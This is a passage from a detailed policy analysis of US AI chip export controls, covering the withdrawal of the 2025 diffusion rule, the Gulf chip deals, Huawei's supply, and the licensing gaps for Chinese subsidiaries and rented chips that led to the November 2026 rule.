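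The smuggling evidence bears on that question more directly, but it is uneven. Anthropic mentioned 53,000 banned chips, worth $12 million in all, that went to China through a South Korean company. They averaged about $226 each, while an H100 cost around $25,000, so they were not the processors at issue. The more relevant case was in Singapore, where prosecutors alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers with Nvidia chips. Anthropic described them as going to DeepSeek. That sum could buy more than 10,000 chips at H100 prices, and BIS had previously required no licence for most buyers in Singapore.

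Anthropic proposed several changes:

- Countries with strong data centre security and technology controls should be able to move up a tier.
- A country at high risk of smuggling should have to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 chips from US companies. It would have to align its export controls with America's, act against smuggling and remote access from China, and stop its companies working with the Chinese military.
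- BIS should lower the limit of about 1,700 H100s that a Tier 2 buyer could order without a licence, an order worth roughly $40 million. Anthropic gave no new figure and left that to the committee of government departments that reviews buyers.
- Congress and the administration should give BIS more money and analysts for enforcement.

The first of these would have addressed much of Poland's complaint, because the published rule set out no way of leaving Tier 2. Microsoft also asked for more resources for the Commerce Department. The rule's supporters and critics were closer on these points than their rhetoric suggested.

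Anthropic had commercial reasons for its view too. It sold access to closed models and competed with Chinese developers, and it did not sell chips or run data centres in Tier 2. It said a chip shortage was holding American developers back, and a rule that kept more chips in the United States would probably have eased that shortage. It also asked for export restrictions on certain model weights, which would have affected it little because it did not sell copies of its own.

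Two non-profit groups responded to the rule from opposite sides. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in its *Public Comment re Bureau of Industry and Security Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that American developers need users around the world because those users supply data for research. The rule would have cut off little of this data, since it left API access open everywhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worries that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, wrote about how export controls might support a coordinated pause in dangerous AI development. MIRI's *Response to RFC on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) is dated 14 May, after the Commerce Department had announced its decision to withdraw the rule.

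### The announcement of 13 May

Comments on the rule were due by 15 May, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, which the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg sent to clients in January. Polskie Radio reported that Standerski had told a Polish parliamentary committee that the new administration would review feedback until then. The Commerce Department announced the withdrawal two days before the deadline.

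In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (BIS, 2025), the department said that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The companies had been making the first two points since January, and Poland and the Commission had been making the third. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. He promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" of sharing American AI technology with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. BIS said it would publish a regulation to formalise the withdrawal and issue a replacement "in the future".

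The department gave no date for the replacement and did not describe it. In *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring expected a simpler replacement that would take account of the Gulf states, Southeast Asia, India and Israel. Another firm, Steptoe, noted speculation that Washington would bring chips into its trade negotiations with individual countries.

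### Three guidance documents

On the same day, BIS published three documents about China, explaining to companies how it interpreted existing regulations without creating new ones.

BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) applies that prohibition to Chinese AI chips. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, service or use an item subject to US export law, knowing that someone has violated that law in connection with it. BIS reasoned that the chips were subject to US law because Chinese designers probably used American software, or factories made the chips with equipment derived from American technology. Sending the design to the factory and sending the finished chips back would then each have required a licence, and BIS thought it highly likely that nobody had obtained one. It therefore presumed a violation for three Huawei chips, the Ascend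 910B, 910C and 910D, and warned that users anywhere could face fines or prison. It exempted people who obtained a chip only to analyse it.

BIS softened its summary of the guidance on Ascend chips within days. Snyder (2025), in *BIS Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, repeats what seems to be the first version, that using the chips violates US export controls "anywhere in the world". The later press release only alerts industry to "the risks" of using them. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) records the updated release on 16 May. The guidance still covered every company in the world, and Crowell & Moring's lawyers thought it amounted to a prohibition. Broadband Breakfast, a telecoms news service, reported that China's Commerce Ministry protested.

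This guidance partly addressed the companies' argument that the rule would drive friendly countries to China. The United States was dropping its limits on how many American chips Malaysia could buy while threatening anyone there who bought Huawei chips.

Under a policy statement from BIS (2025), a seller or cloud provider may need a licence if it knows that American chips will train a model for a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the model will serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The same applies to Americans who support such training. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a company cannot protect itself by not asking. BIS could also put a foreign company on its blacklist, the Entity List, even if the company has not violated any rules. The press release said the statement covered both training and running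 Chinese models, but it covers only training.

The diffusion rule had dealt with rented chips through a red flag and a promise from buyers. These applied only to very large models, but they covered customers from every country outside Tier 1. The new statement had no size threshold. It named only the embargoed countries and Macau, and depended on a military or weapons use that a cloud company could rarely see.

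The last document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), lists eleven warning signs for sellers. One is a customer that had never bought advanced chips before the controls of October 2022. Others include a home address on a large order, a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling, and a cloud provider that cannot confirm its users are not headquartered in China. BIS recommended extra scrutiny for data centres that can run more than 10 megawatts of advanced chips, enough for about 7,000 H100s.

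Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused*, a legal commentary, explains that the BIS documents give exporters "knowledge", so a company that ignores a listed warning sign may need a licence it otherwise would not. BIS was now relying on sellers' own checks to catch diversion, instead of on quotas that officials would have counted.

### A rule in force that nobody enforced

The May 2025 press release could not itself repeal the rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* reported that BIS had begun a rescission and planned to publish a notice, which was more exact than Crowell & Moring's statement that BIS had "formally rescinded" the rule. BIS did not publish the notice until November 2026. Until then, the licence requirements stayed in the federal regulations, and a company that ignored them was protected only by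 Kessler's instruction to his staff, which he or a successor could have changed.

BIS continued to enforce the older chip controls, as Steptoe reminded its clients. Buyers in Warsaw could therefore go back to ordering as before, except that Chinese-owned ones still needed a licence. The rule had let buyers in much of the Middle East and Central Asia order up to 1,699 H100s a year without a licence, and BIS did not say in its announcement whether they could still do so.

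### How durable the policy was

The withdrawal is good evidence about how long a policy like this can last, but almost no evidence about whether the limits would have worked. No country ever reached its quota, and no data centre operator lost an order because of one, so the companies' prediction that Tier 2 countries would turn to Huawei and Anthropic's prediction that the quotas would stop smuggling were never tested. In its announcement, the Commerce Department objected to the burden the limits imposed and the offence they caused, but did not argue that they would have failed to keep chips out of China.

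The new administration kept the chip controls on rivals that it inherited from 2022 and 2023, and extended them to the H20 in April 2025, but it dropped the rule that applied to everyone else. This suggests that limits on friendly countries are politically weaker than limits on rivals, because friendly countries have embassies, customers and lobbyists in Washington, and American companies want to sell to them.

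Timing also mattered, though how much is unclear. If BIS had published the same rule a year earlier, it might have had signed agreements with governments and a list of approved data centre operators by January 2025. Having spent money on compliance, those operators would have had a reason to defend a system that kept out less prepared rivals. Instead, the rule faced critics who stood to lose a great deal before almost anyone had gained from it.

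Before the change of government, Standerski said that the limits ran to 2027 but that a new administration might arrange the world completely differently, which made public procurement hard to plan in Poland and elsewhere in Europe. This uncertainty remained after the withdrawal. In December 2025 Swiss AmCham (2025), the Swiss-American chamber of commerce, was still telling its members that no final successor to the rule had appeared.

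## Where countries outside Tier 1 got AI chips after the withdrawal

Microsoft and Oracle had warned that buyers who could not get American chips would get Chinese ones. The eighteen months after the withdrawal provide the best evidence so far on that warning, but the evidence is limited because the United States turned few buyers away.

From May 2025, BIS enforced the chip licence requirement only for countries in its groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from some close partners. It set out this policy in July 2026, in the preamble to a rule titled *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The 2023 headquarters test also still applied. India, Brazil, Malaysia and Poland were in none of these groups, so their own companies could buy any number of American chips without a licence. On 19 November 2026, BIS began requiring licences for Brazil, Malaysia and three other countries.

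The Gulf states needed US licences throughout. They had money, very large plans for AI and good relations with China, so they had more reason than most countries to look for another seller if approval was slow.

### The Gulf agreements

On 15 May 2025, two days after the Commerce Department announced the withdrawal, President Trump was in Abu Dhabi to see the plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus. According to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati company G42 would lead a group of American partners on the project, which would begin with a 1-gigawatt data centre. The two governments also agreed a general framework. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* promised that the campus would meet "robust US security standards" but did not list them.

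The White House said the UAE had offered to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. The UAE would also bring its national security regulations closer to America's, with strong protections against the diversion of American technology. Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year.

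The matching clause served part of the same purpose as the diffusion rule's 50 percent limit for American cloud companies. Its weakness is that the Emirates could count investment in American data centres that would have been built anyway.

The chips came more slowly than the announcements. Al Otaiba (2025) said in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* that 200 megawatts of the campus, 4 percent of the total, were planned for 2026. The Commerce Department approved the first big purchases on 19 November 2025, six months after the ceremony. According to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, which BIS was still discussing with them when it announced the approvals.

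Soliman (2026) calls the approach "compute diplomacy" in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, a memo for the Middle East Institute. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* that, on the day of the approvals, Humain said it meant to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times as many as it had permission for. Its latest programme with Nvidia, announced in October 2026, is for around 27,000 chips.

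The Emirates then got much better terms than Saudi Arabia. Since 10 July 2026 the following buyers there have been able to receive advanced chips without a licence:

- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or contractors;
- G42 and its subsidiary Core42;
- eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

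Everyone else in the country still needs a licence. BIS can add a company to the list. The Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide and must consult the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The diffusion rule also gave the Departments of Defense and Energy a role in the decision, and it set no deadline for companies like G42.

The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027. To keep them without a new application, both firms must "become U.S. companies" by then. BIS did not define the phrase, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). It could mean moving a registered office, selling control to Americans, or something in between.

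BIS justified the decision mainly on grounds other than AI, citing in the preamble Emirati help against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also linked the decision to Washington's strategy towards Iran.

Qatar came last, on 23 November 2026, when the Commerce Department (2026) agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Of these, 100,000 are for QAI, the national AI company, and 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. The conditions cover physical and remote access and checks on customers. The department linked the deal to a wider economic partnership, which it valued at $1.2 trillion or more.

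### The Gulf quantities beside the old limits

The diffusion rule's limits are in TPP, so these numbers have to be converted to compare them. A GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000 and a B200 about 36,000. The Commerce Department didn't say which chips Qatar would get, but it valued the exports at tens of billions of dollars. 300,000 H100s at about $25,000 each would cost only $7.5 billion, so the table assumes GB300s.

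| Chips | Status | Millions of TPP | Multiple of the standard country limit (790) | Multiple of one company's national limit in 2027 (5,064) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42 and Humain, 35,000 GB300s each | Licensed, November 2025 | 2,100 each | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| QAI, 100,000 chips | Agreed, November 2026 | 6,000 | 7.6 | 1.2 |
| All of Qatar, 300,000 chips | Agreed, November 2026 | 18,000 | 23 | 3.6 |
| Emirates, 500,000 chips a year | Reported, May 2025 | 30,000 a year | 38 | 5.9 |
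| Abu Dhabi campus when complete | Planned | 90,000 | 114 | 18 |

The last row uses Lennart Heim's estimate that a 5-gigawatt campus could support up to 2.5 million B200s, more than any other AI project announced by then. The National (2025), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported the estimate.

The deals look generous compared with the country limit, which caused most of the anger in January 2025, but the first licences were not generous compared with the limit for an approved national company. If G42 had obtained national validated end user status, the rule would have let it install 1,582.5 million TPP by the end of 2025, somewhat less than its licence allowed. Its limit would have risen to 2,690 million by the second quarter of 2026 and to about twice what the licence allowed by the end of that year. Harithas listed the Emirates among the possible winners from the rule, and that judgement holds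 up well for the period until July 2026.

Even if the Emirates had used a doubled country limit and G42 its full national allowance, the two together would have covered only about 6,600 million TPP, or 7 percent of the finished campus. American cloud companies could have supplied the rest only within their own 7 percent limits, so between them they would have needed to own the equivalent of about 75 million H100s. The Emirates would have had to scale back or delay by many years the ambition that the Rhodium Group analysts thought the percentage limits were aimed at.

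Qatar's deal also uses a different unit from the rule. If Qatar's limit is a number of chips rather than an amount of TPP, the computing power it allows will rise with each new chip generation through 2028. The G42 and Humain licences avoided this because their limits were set in GB300 equivalents.

### The American AI Exports Program

Outside the three rich Gulf countries covered by agreements, the administration's main initiative is the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered on 23 July 2025 and the Commerce Department launched that October. The law firm Baker Botts says the program aims to extend American leadership in AI and reduce other countries' dependence on technology from foreign adversaries. Officials now call it the American SI Exports Program because a later executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal documents.

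Companies, rather than countries, join the program by forming a consortium and proposing a package that covers every layer of an AI system: hardware, data, models, security and applications. If the Commerce Department designates the package, American commercial diplomats offer it to foreign governments and customers from a "menu" (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Designated packages get faster export control reviews, priority in talks between governments and priority referrals for federal financing.

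The American AI Exports Program started slowly. In March 2026, Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described a rollout marred by delays and confusion. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* invited proposals from 1 April to 30 June, and the agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026) counted 78 applications. On 16 November, the Commerce Department chose 33 of them. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) counted only 19 different lead companies, including Microsoft and IBM, because several lead more than one consortium.

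IANS also notes that selection gives a consortium government support but no export contract. The list therefore shows who may sell with official help, but not what any Tier 2 country has bought. A second route opened on 30 November for companies that already have a specific foreign deal, and they need to supply only the layers that the deal requires.

*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argued in June that the administration risked approving deals that industry would pursue anyway, and that it should use the programme as a tool of economic policy towards other states. The Salesforce package partly supports this argument. The company says its technology is already used for government work in more than 30 countries, so the programme's help may change little there. The package also runs on Salesforce's own cloud, so a government buying it would get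 a service and not chips of its own.

The programme could matter more in countries that cannot match what the Gulf states offered. A ministry in Kenya cannot invest a trillion dollars, but it might use a federal loan. Faster reviews will also help buyers in Malaysia and Brazil, who now need licences. The department chose the 33 consortia on the same day that BIS filed the regulation imposing those licences.

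### What China could supply

For buyers who could not get American chips, the main alternative was Huawei's Ascend series. The supply available to them depended on how many of these chips Huawei could make and how many it could spare.

In June 2025 Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. He did not publish a method, and as an official who runs the controls, he had a reason to report that they were working. In September Bloomberg, citing people familiar with Huawei's plans, reported that the company intended to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, more than Kessler's maximum. The 2026 figure was a target, and the people who described it may have had reasons to overstate it.

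Huawei's 910C has a TPP of about 12,000. By Kessler's figure, Huawei's entire 2025 output came to at most 2,400 million TPP, which would have filled the standard allowances of three of the roughly 150 Tier 2 countries. The Commerce Department licensed chips totaling 4,200 million TPP to G42 and Humain in one day. Huawei's 2026 target comes to 7,200 million TPP, which equals nine standard allowances and is less than half of what Qatar may receive by the end of 2028.

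These totals also overstate what was available for export, because Chinese developers wanted the chips themselves. DeepSeek says Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips already handle a substantial share of live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). This is evidence that the chips are good enough to run a popular model for paying customers, but not that they can train one.

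Epoch AI (2026) estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest. It attributed the gap to chips, since China has plenty of electricity but Huawei makes far fewer processors than Nvidia and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Seven percent of Colossus 2's capacity in March 2026 is equivalent to about 20,000 H200s. Even if Horinger has doubled in capacity since then, it would still have less than the diffusion rule's standard limit for a single country.

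### The Ascend servers in Malaysia

The best-known attempt to export Huawei's Ascend chips was in Malaysia. On 19 May 2025, six days after BIS warned against using the chips anywhere in the world, deputy communications minister Teo Nie Ching said the country would deploy 3,000 of them by 2026 in a national AI project. Her office withdrew the remarks the next day without giving a reason, and Huawei said it had not sold any Ascend chips in Malaysia.

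Even if each unit was a server with eight 910Cs, which is a generous assumption, the project would have held 24,000 chips, or 288 million TPP. That is a little over a third of Malaysia's standard limit under the rule, and small compared with the American chips already on order for data centres in Johor.

The Malaysian government may have retreated because it feared American penalties, or because the project was never as firm as the minister made it sound. If it feared penalties, part of Huawei's weakness abroad came from American law rather than poor supply. Washington could threaten a government for buying Huawei's chips because that government also wanted Nvidia's.

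### American chips for China itself

The United States stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 there in return for a quarter of the proceeds. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then took effect on 15 January 2026. For chips in the H200's class, it replaced the presumption of denial for China and Macau with a case-by-case review. The text in the Federal Register (2026) requires the exporter to certify that supply in the United States is sufficient, that making the chips will not take factory capacity from American buyers, and that the recipient has adequate security. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips. Baker McKenzie's lawyers also list checks on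 customers and on remote access. Exporters still need a licence, and the new treatment does not cover Nvidia's best chips.

CNAS estimated that China could buy nearly 900,000 H200s under this policy, which is a ceiling and not a record of deliveries. Those chips would total about 14.2 billion TPP, or 18 times the standard limit that the diffusion rule had set for Poland, a US ally that it left out of Tier 1 in January 2025.

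The sales also affect what China can export. If Chinese developers can buy H200s, they need fewer Ascends, which leaves Huawei with more to sell abroad. But the sales could also reduce exports, because Huawei's home market pays for its factories, and losing part of that market to Nvidia would slow their growth. Nobody has published an estimate that separates the two effects.

Policy could tighten again. According to Hancock, members of Congress want to attach several chip control bills to the annual defence act, and the turmoil at Nvidia after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left in November 2026 has given them a new argument for the bills.

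### How strong the alternative was

In 2025 a Tier 2 country that wanted a large AI data centre had no real alternative to American chips. Huawei could not have equipped more than a few countries even if it had exported everything it made. Gulf buyers therefore kept planning around Nvidia's products, even though they needed licences and waited months or years for them. G42 had already removed its Huawei equipment to gain access to American chips.

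This is evidence against Glueck's prediction that the rule would immediately give China most of the world market, but it does not test his longer-run argument about foreign money for Chinese factories, because the quotas never applied. Most Tier 2 buyers could get all the Nvidia chips they wanted, so their decision not to buy from Huawei shows only that they preferred the better product when both were legal. The five countries that came under licensing in November 2026 may provide a better test if BIS refuses many applications.

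By the end of 2026 the Chinese alternative to American chips had improved, mostly for running models. The strongest open models are Chinese, anyone can download them, and DeepSeek has shown that Huawei's Ascend chips can serve one of them to many users. A ministry that wants a chatbot in its own language could plausibly run one of these models on Ascend chips, if it could get the chips. A company still could not train a leading model this way, and Horinger suggests that even Chinese companies would struggle to do so on Huawei's chips alone.

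### Bargains and published tiers

BIS promised a replacement for the diffusion rule in May 2025, but according to Morgan Lewis, Kessler told Congress on 14 July 2026 that the administration no longer intended to write one. Individual agreements are therefore the lasting policy for the Gulf, and Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati regulation to be the template for other partners.

The predictability of a chip export policy depends less on its form than on whether the next administration, or the same one a year later, wants to keep it. The rule's published tiers should have made planning easier, since a company in Abu Dhabi could look up how many chips it might own in any quarter until the end of 2027. But the tiers lasted four months and never applied, so a Polish ministry that had planned around them would have been no better off. Morrison Foerster's lawyers say it was unclear after May 2025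 which parts of the old rule still held. Under the agreements that followed, G42 waited six months for its first large licence, then no longer needed licences at all, and now has until April to meet an undefined requirement to become American. Malaysian buyers went from needing no licence to needing one within three days of BIS filing the regulation.

Washington got more from countries by bargaining with them than it had asked for under the rule, which required Tier 2 governments only to cooperate on export controls and technology security. The Emirates and Qatar also promised very large investments, and the Emirates' help against Iran counted in their favour. The drawback is that a government may get chips because it is rich or useful in a war, regardless of its record on smuggling.

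BIS also has this leverage only where it requires a licence. When it stopped enforcing the worldwide licence requirement, it gave up the chance to ask India, Poland or Malaysia for anything in exchange for chips. For eighteen months Malaysia could host very large data centres without signing the kind of agreement Anthropic had proposed, and by November 2026 BIS considered the risk of diversion there unacceptable.

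The security terms are the hardest part to compare, because the diffusion rule's terms were public and those in the agreements mostly are not. Anyone could read the 19 paragraphs of the old annex, including the six-month clause, and point out gaps. For the Gulf, the Commerce Department has announced "rigorous" requirements and named the subjects they cover. Morgan Lewis reports that some Emirati companies have built compliance systems to meet American demands on physical security, cybersecurity and diversion, and expects Washington to hold other companies in the region to similar standards. The private terms may well be stricter, since officials can fit them to one operator and one site. But a Saudi or Kenyan company that wants to qualify cannot read them in advance, and researchers outside the government cannot check whether they would stop a thief from copying model weights stored at a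 site.

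## Chips rented or rerouted through third countries, and the November 2026 rule

After the withdrawal, companies from arms-embargoed countries had three possible ways to get access to American chips through countries such as Malaysia, whose own companies needed no licence. They could buy chips through a subsidiary abroad, though BIS maintains that this always needed a licence. They could rent time on chips in a foreign data centre, which was generally legal. They could also obtain chips that a middleman had diverted from their declared destination, which was a crime.

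### Purchases by subsidiaries

Under the 2025 rule's headquarters test, a Chinese company's unit in Malaysia would have had no better chance of a licence than its parent in Beijing.

Nobody has established how many chips Chinese-owned subsidiaries outside China bought after BIS stopped enforcing the rule, and the highest figures have the least evidence. Freifeld's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* quotes Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, as saying that Chinese companies had been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200 and GB300) "very likely at scale". Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* (2026) repeats a claim that the total was in the hundreds of thousands. If the chips were B200s, 200,000 would have the same total processing performance as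 all the 910C chips that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026.

*Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips* (Hawkins, Bloomberg, June 2026) reported that officials were looking into such shipments, but that it was unclear whether any had taken place. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, also said the number was unclear, but noted that purchase orders to Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries operate, had surged over the past year. That is weak evidence, because American and local companies were building data centres there too.

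Nvidia and its competitor AMD face separate controls on sales to Chinese customers anywhere, so any gap could only have helped the companies that assemble their chips into servers, though those companies sell most of the hardware. Some sellers acted as if the old requirement still applied. For example, Hawkins mentions applications for licences to ship advanced Nvidia chips to Alibaba in Malaysia.

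### Rented chips

In 2009 BIS advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power over a network, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A data centre in Johor could therefore rent its chips to a company that could not lawfully have bought them.

The 2025 rule would have restricted such renting only for the largest training runs, through the renting promise and the red flag for cloud providers. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 9,600 chips for a year. A Chinese company could have rented several thousand chips for months without coming near that amount of computation, and it could have rented any number of chips to run models.

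Harithas cites a forecast that ByteDance would lease 628 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia by 2027. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, that would power about 450,000 H100s, nine times the standard limit for a whole Tier 2 country. The true number of chips is probably lower, because the leases were only forecast and some of the space would hold ordinary servers.

Rentals are hard to count from outside because they leave no customs record, and BIS gave no estimate in its press release for the November 2026 rule. The House of Representatives had already passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill on this kind of rental, by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*).

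### Diverted shipments

The best-documented cases involve diversion, though they don't give a reliable total. The Singapore prosecution described earlier concerned servers worth $390 million. A larger case involved chips that Huawei obtained from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote that Huawei had used a shell company to order "potentially millions" of them.

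Kessler estimated Huawei's own 2025 output at no more than 200,000 AI chips. One finished Huawei chip can contain two of the processors that TSMC made, but even at two per chip, a million processors would have been enough for 500,000 chips, or more than two years of production at that rate.

In the most recent case, US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, also reports that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. According to a headline that ran alongside The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule*, the relationship had enabled more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China. At $25,000 each, that would buy about 280,000 H100s, or fewer of the newer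 and more expensive chips.

The quotas in the 2025 rule could have limited the loss in a case like this, even if nobody noticed that the buyer was dishonest. 280,000 H100s is 5.6 times the standard limit for a country, so a Singaporean buyer without special status could not have lawfully received that many between 2025 and 2027.

The rule also tried to track the chips it allowed. Besides the half-yearly reports, a company with universal status had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries under that status or building a data centre in a new country, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulations. The weak point was the low-volume exception, as Patel and colleagues had warned.

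### The argument over a licensing gap

The dispute over subsidiaries that broke out in May 2026 arose from the way BIS had drafted the 2025 rule. That rule required a licence for the top-end chips in 3A090.a for every destination, so BIS removed them from the November 2023 headquarters provision, which was no longer necessary for them. The provision still covered the less powerful chips in 3A090.b.

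When BIS stopped enforcing the 2025 rule, exporters generally understood that the older licence requirements still applied to about 45 countries, including China and most of the Middle East, but BIS had not mentioned Chinese companies elsewhere. Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore might therefore need a licence for a weaker chip, which an older provision still covered, but not for Nvidia's best one.

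| Period | Provision covering a top-end chip sold to a Chinese company's unit in Singapore | What BIS told exporters |
|---|---|---|
| From November 2023 | Licence if the seller knew of the Chinese parent | Apply for a licence |
| From January 2025 | Licence for any buyer in any country | Comply with the new rule from 15 May 2025 |
| From May 2025 | The same worldwide licence, still in the regulations | BIS would not enforce the rule |
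| From 31 May 2026 | The same worldwide licence | BIS was enforcing it for buyers with a Chinese parent |

On 29 May 2026 an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" argued that the United States now had no effective restrictions on Chinese companies' access to the most advanced chips. The memo spread quickly through the government. Hawkins reports that people outside the administration wrote it.

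BIS responded two days later that it was still enforcing the 2023 requirement outside the older group of countries. It reasoned that its promise not to enforce the 2025 rule had never covered chips for companies with a Chinese parent, because the requirement for those chips was older than that rule. A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the agency was clarifying requirements in place since 2023. Another official, speaking anonymously to Hawkins, denied that there had ever been a gap and said companies that had shipped chips to Chinese firms without a licence had broken the law.

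Some officials and export control lawyers privately disagreed. The memo also claimed, without evidence, that BIS had given a company a written opinion in spring 2026 confirming that it needed no licence. The anonymous BIS official called this false. When Hawkins asked whether BIS had sent anything else in writing to that effect, the official said the agency was reviewing its records.

BIS has the better case on the text, because the worldwide licence requirement was still in the regulations and a company that sold Blackwell servers to a Chinese subsidiary without a licence was violating them. Its case on what it had told exporters is much weaker. On 12 May 2026, nineteen days before the statement, GAO found that the May 2025 announcement set out a "blanket non-enforcement policy" for everyone the rule covered. GAO concluded that this policy was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department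 should have sent to Congress. The department had argued that the announcement was only a first step towards a new regulation, and it does not appear to have told GAO that Chinese subsidiaries were an exception.

Whether the 2023 or the 2025 wording applies affects what a prosecutor would have to prove. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies that License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) interprets the non-enforcement policy as a return to the 2023 requirement, which applied only if the seller knew about the parent. But BIS based its statement on the 2025 wording. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026) warns that this wording imposes strict liability, so a seller can break the law without knowing who is behind the buyer. BIS was therefore using a stricter provision from a rule it had promised to drop.

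BIS told "bona fide operators" of data centres that they could keep using, storing and servicing equipment until further notice, and it did not try to recover any chips. Baker McKenzie's lawyers note that BIS did not define "bona fide operators". The exemption suggests that BIS thought some data centres might hold chips that needed a licence and never had one, though it does not show how many. FDD drew attention to the exemption because the chips would stay where they were.

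According to Hawkins, the administration twice drafted rules that would have settled the matter, but neither took effect. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) describes a regulation meant to replace parts of the 2025 rule with a "more streamlined framework". BIS sent it to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and had withdrawn it by 13 March.

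### The chip factories

The same drafting choice may have opened a second gap, for companies that manufacture chips to other companies' designs. In January 2025, after the Huawei case, BIS issued a separate rule requiring these manufacturers to presume that an advanced chip was a controlled data centre chip unless certain checks showed otherwise.

That presumption only helps if a controlled chip needs a licence for its destination. The factory rule did not create its own licence requirement but relied on the worldwide one, which BIS was no longer generally enforcing. Saif Khan, who worked on both rules in the Biden administration, told Hawkins that BIS had arguably nullified the factory rule without changing its text. A shell company in Malaysia with no visible Chinese parent might have been able to order advanced chips without a licence, much as Huawei's intermediary had.

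BIS also denied that this gap existed. In June it published *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), which answers only one question, confirming that the May statement also covered servers containing the chips. Warren noted that the file's original name referred to the factory rule and that BIS had later changed the name without explanation. In July she asked Kessler for all drafts of the document and any letters BIS had sent to companies about the licence requirements.

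Republicans shared the concern. John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on competition with China, thanked Kessler for closing the first gap and asked him to make clear that the factory rule was still in effect (Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

### The licence for data centres

On 19 November 2026, BIS published the rule that replaced the 2025 text, and it took effect the same day. Like the 2025 rule, it is an interim final rule, and comments are due by 19 January 2027.

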